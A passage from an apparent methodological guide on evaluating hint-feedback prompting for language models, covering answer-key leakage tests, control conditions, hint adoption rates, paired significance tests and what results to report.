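The permutation test also misses tuning on the test set, which breaks one of the conditions for a trustworthy score. If researchers chose a prompt's wording by its test score, the answer key influenced the prompt before the run began, and the runs with the real and shuffled keys both use that wording. To detect this, researchers would have to repeat the choice with a shuffled key and see whether a different wording won. Testing the finished procedure on new questions is more practical, and it also helps with contamination, which the permutation test misses too.

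Hints saved from an earlier stage can hide a real leak. In Igitkhanian and Arakelyan's experiment, the models had the correct answers when they wrote the hints. If a hint contained the answer, the model had up to three attempts to write one without it, and after that the program masked the answer. Someone who shuffled the answer key but reused the saved hints would see no change in the prompts, so the test has to start from the first stage that could have used the key. Even then, it can't detect an agent that finds the real answers online, since shuffling a local file doesn't change web pages.

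### Control conditions

Once the procedure has passed, control conditions can show where its gain comes from. Each condition keeps the round 1 answers and changes what happens next.

| Condition | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Original prompt again, no hint | Changes due to sampling alone |
| Round 2 prompt with the hint removed | The new wording and worked examples |
| Sham hint, such as "1" for every question | The effect of having any hint, including a prompt to check |
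| The model's answer to another question | The same, but with realistic values |
| A plausible wrong answer | The pull of a wrong hint |
| The correct answer | What a real leak would be worth |
| A vote over independent answers at a matched budget | Whether the extra calls are more useful without hints |

Under greedy decoding, the evaluator learns almost nothing from the first condition, because the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer. The few changes would come from rounding. The evaluator should either sample the answers or reword the prompt. One rewording might happen to suit the model, so averaging over several is better.

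Removing the hint means removing every reference to it, including those in the worked examples, because a model given a blank hint may invent one or ask for it.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, used unrelated hints as a control when testing small reasoning models. They cut off incorrect solutions at four points between 20% and 90% of their length. The models then continued with no added text, a phrase such as "Wait, let me double-check", a hint about the problem, or a hint about a different problem. Unrelated hints helped little, the phrases helped modestly, and relevant hints helped much more. Extra text alone therefore can't explain the benefit of the relevant hints.

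In this control, a letter taken from another multiple-choice question is also a valid option. With four options, it will be correct about a quarter of the time, so the evaluator should record which hints are correct.

An evaluator can test plausible wrong hints without using the answer key to choose them. Guo and colleagues sampled each question without a hint, then chose hinted options that ranged from rarely picked to almost always picked, without checking which were correct. The evaluator can then separate right hints from wrong ones when scoring. The condition that hints the correct answer does require the key to choose the hint, so its score is only a diagnostic.

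Choosing questions by their first result can also distort measured accuracy. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly on any call, an independent second call will correctly answer 40% of the questions it first got wrong. Lee and colleagues tested their method on problems that Qwen3-4B had solved in at most 4 of 16 attempts. Those attempts would have understated the model's ability on these problems, but the team measured its baseline with new attempts.

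For the vote, the evaluator has to decide what to match. Wang and colleagues give the cost of a procedure as

c = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompt and reply tokens and α₁ and α₂ are their prices. Suppose a prompt with worked examples has 2,000 tokens and a reply has 300. Two hinted calls then use 4,600 tokens, while eight independent answers, which share one prompt, use 4,400. Matching by calls would compare the hinted run with two answers, and matching by tokens would compare it with eight.

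### The hint adoption rate

The hint adoption rate is the share of replies whose final answer matches the hint. It needs a baseline, because the model would often have given the same answer anyway. The baseline is the share of replies that give that answer to the same prompt with only the hint removed.

Here are invented results for 1,000 questions with a base accuracy of 60%. They are averages over many draws.

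| Round 2 | Accuracy (%) | Adoption rate (%) | Same answer without the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no hint | 60.0 | – | – |
| Round 2 prompt, no hint | 61.5 | – | – |
| Answer to another question | 62.0 | 1 | 1 |
| The model's own base answer | 64.0 | 84 | 65 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 51.0 | 38 | 15 |
| Correct answer | 83.0 | 83 | 61.5 |
| Vote with the same number of tokens | 67.0 | – | – |

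Hint feedback raises accuracy from 60% to 64%, but the new wording alone accounts for 1.5 of those 4 percentage points. An irrelevant hint adds only another 0.5, so having a hint has little effect by itself. The content of the model's own answer matters, since it raises the adoption rate from 65% to 84%.

To see whether the model is checking its hints, the evaluator has to separate the right ones from the wrong ones:

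| Base answer | Questions | Repeated without the hint | Repeated with the hint | Right in round 2 without the hint | Right in round 2 with the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 492 | 558 | 492 | 558 |
| Wrong | 400 | 158 | 282 | 123 | 82 |

The hint keeps the model from changing 66 right answers, but it also keeps it from correcting 41 wrong ones. The net gain of 25 questions accounts for the 2.5 points the hint adds to accuracy on the new wording. A model that simply tended to repeat its earlier answers would produce this pattern. If the hint had prompted useful checking, the model should have corrected more wrong answers with the hint than without it.

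In this example, the hints give a real gain without leakage, but a user would do better to use the tokens for a vote. The correct-answer condition scored 83%, so if a hinted procedure came close to that on these questions, the evaluator should look for a leak.

### Testing whether the text gives the answer away

A different kind of test measures how much of the answer a model can get from the added text without solving the problem. Lee and colleagues used one on their own system, in which a small model can send short questions to a stronger one. The stronger model never receives the original problem, but its reply might still reveal the answer.

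One leakage test ran the small model eight times on each of 100 hard problems and collected the first successful reply from every run that asked for help, which gave 692 replies covering 98 problems. Qwen3-4B then had to answer with its thinking mode turned off, without a long train of reasoning. It scored 10.20% with the problem alone and 12.16% with the reply added.

The small difference suggests that most replies did not give the answer away, but it doesn't rule out occasional leaks. If about 2% of the replies had stated the answer and Qwen3-4B had copied it each time, accuracy would have risen by the same amount. Leaks at that rate are too few to explain the system's main result, a rise in single-attempt accuracy from 4.84% to 16.85% across 1,158 hard problems.

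The result would be stronger with a third condition in which the added text states the correct answer. If accuracy then stayed low, the test would be too insensitive to detect a leak. The test is likely to miss information that takes some reasoning to use, such as a list of answers known to be wrong.

A large rise would not prove that the key had leaked either. Zheng and colleagues' plain prompt works much like this test, because the model writes no reasoning, and its accuracy rose sharply when the hints came from a stronger prompt. Those hints revealed many correct answers, but they came from the model, not the key. Only the permutation test can separate these two sources.

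### Finding where the answer first appears

Cheng and colleagues looked for where a reasoning trace first states the correct answer. They split each trace from a stronger model into ten parts of similar length and gave weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. The weaker models either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning. For each partial trace, they took the most common of five answers.

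On AIME problems, they searched for the correct integer as a standalone number. Answers to multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles can be worded in many ways, so they asked another model to find the first complete statement of the answer. They checked 50 of that model's judgments on each of these two benchmarks and agreed with all of them, though the true error rate on each could still be as high as about 6%.

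The table shows how often a weaker model first became correct before the trace had stated the full answer.

| Benchmark | Had to answer at once (%) | Could continue reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5 | 88.1 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 40.1 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 64.4 | – |

On AIME, models mainly took answers from the partial traces in one condition and used the same traces to start on the solution in the other. The multiple-choice figure is high partly because the weaker models could often answer without help. On the logic puzzles, models that had to answer immediately had typically seen 82.8% of the solution's entries when they first answered correctly, so a model can be correct "before the full answer" and still have seen most of it.

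The method has other limits. Using ten parts shows only roughly where the answer first appears. An AIME answer such as 12 can also turn up as an intermediate result, which would make the answer seem to appear earlier than it did. A search for an exact number would miss an equivalent expression.

With hint feedback, the evaluator first has to remove the sentences that repeat the hints, as with the answer-first rate. The evaluator could then cut each reply at several points, ask for an immediate answer at each one, and track how the answer changes. A model that gives the hinted answer at every point may be copying, while one that switches to another answer and later returns to the hinted one has at least considered an alternative.

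### Whether the gain could be luck

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 got about 8 more of the 1,319 GSM8K questions right with hints than without them. Both scores come from the same questions, so a paired test, which uses only the questions whose result changed, is appropriate.

McNemar's exact test does this. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses it to compare a Yiddish language model with a Llama model, explains that questions both models get right or both get wrong carry no information. Let b be the number of questions that turned from wrong to right and c the number that turned from right to wrong. If hints made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. For b greater than c, the p-value is

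p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c tosses)

This is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, from luck alone.

With 8 gains and no losses, p is 2 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.008, which would be good evidence that the hints helped. But Zheng and colleagues do not report how many answers changed. The average number of calls allows up to 66 changes, so there could have been 37 gains and 29 losses. In that case, p would be about 0.4, and the result could easily be luck.

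The net gain of eight right answers passes the usual 5% threshold only if the hints turned at most two right answers wrong. With 10 gains and 2 losses, p is 0.04, but with 11 gains and 3 losses it is 0.06. A transition table would show how many answers changed in each direction, and so whether the gain passes.

The same calculation for GPT-4's other benchmarks shows when the table matters most:

| Benchmark | Net gain | Most changes possible | p with no losses | p with most changes |
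|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 of 1,319 | 66 | 0.008 | 0.4 |
| AQuA | 6 of 254 | 74 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| MATH | 177 of 5,000 | 4,247 | below 0.001 | 0.007 |

The gain on MATH is convincing even in the worst case. The other two depend on numbers that nobody outside the experiment has.

A rough formula helps when planning an experiment. If a share d of n questions changes between right and wrong, the smallest gain that passes the 5% threshold is about

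1.96 × √(d/n)

*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026) reports figures that fit the formula. It compares two ways of giving a model access to past conversations, and their results differed on about a quarter of the questions. The smallest detectable lead of one over the other was 9.4 points with 108 questions, 5.5 with 322 and 2.2 with 1,985. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, if 5% of the results changed, the smallest detectable gain under the formula would be 1.2 points, twice the measured gain.

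### Thirty questions

An AIME set has 30 questions, too few to detect most of the gains reported for hint feedback. When one run with hints is compared to one without, fixing five wrong answers and spoiling no correct ones gives p = 0.06, and fixing six gives p = 0.03. Hints must therefore raise accuracy by at least 20 percentage points to reach p < 0.05, even if they spoil no correct answers. A model that already solves 25 problems can't reach this threshold, because it has only five left to fix.

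The best runs of Test-time Recursive Thinking beat the vote by only one or two problems. Even if those runs solved every problem the vote solved, the p-value would be 1 for a one-problem lead and 0.5 for a two-problem lead.

When a study tests many prompts or models, each difference needs even stronger evidence. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested whether models reject flawed problems. In one comparison, a different prompt raised the number that Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected from 1 of 20 to 7 of 20, including the one it had rejected before (p = 0.03). This was one of 28 planned comparisons, and after correction for all 28, p was 0.66.

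Averaging over many draws reduces only one source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have included. Tian and colleagues' 32 draws per AIME question reduce prediction noise but not data noise, because there are still only 30 questions.

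The evaluator should therefore average the draws for each question and test the 30 differences, rather than treat 32 draws on 30 questions as 960 separate tests. If a hint corrects the answer to one question in all 32 draws and changes nothing else, counting draws gives 32 gains, no losses and a p-value below one in a billion, while counting questions gives one gain and a p-value of 1. Combining several years of AIME problems would reduce data noise more than further draws would.

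### What to report

A reader can check most claims about hint feedback if the evaluator reports the following:

- **Accuracy after every round**, with round 1 given as the single-pass score. For sampled answers, include the number of draws per question.
- **The transition table** between round 1 and the final answer, as counts of questions.
- **Calls and tokens per question**, including prompt tokens and any supporting calls, such as those for image descriptions in the method of Yang and colleagues.
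- **The stopping rule**, stated precisely enough to show whether a new answer must match the previous one or any earlier one.
- **The cap and the fallback**, meaning the maximum number of rounds and the answer used when a run reaches it. The share of runs that reach the cap is more useful than the average length.
- **Invalid outputs**, with their number in each round and what the program did with them. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 replies are unreadable, its accuracy is 60% if they count as wrong and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. The baseline needs the same treatment and the same retries.
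- **Every use of the answer key**, including in choosing prompts, questions, hints or the number of rounds, along with the result of the key-permutation test.
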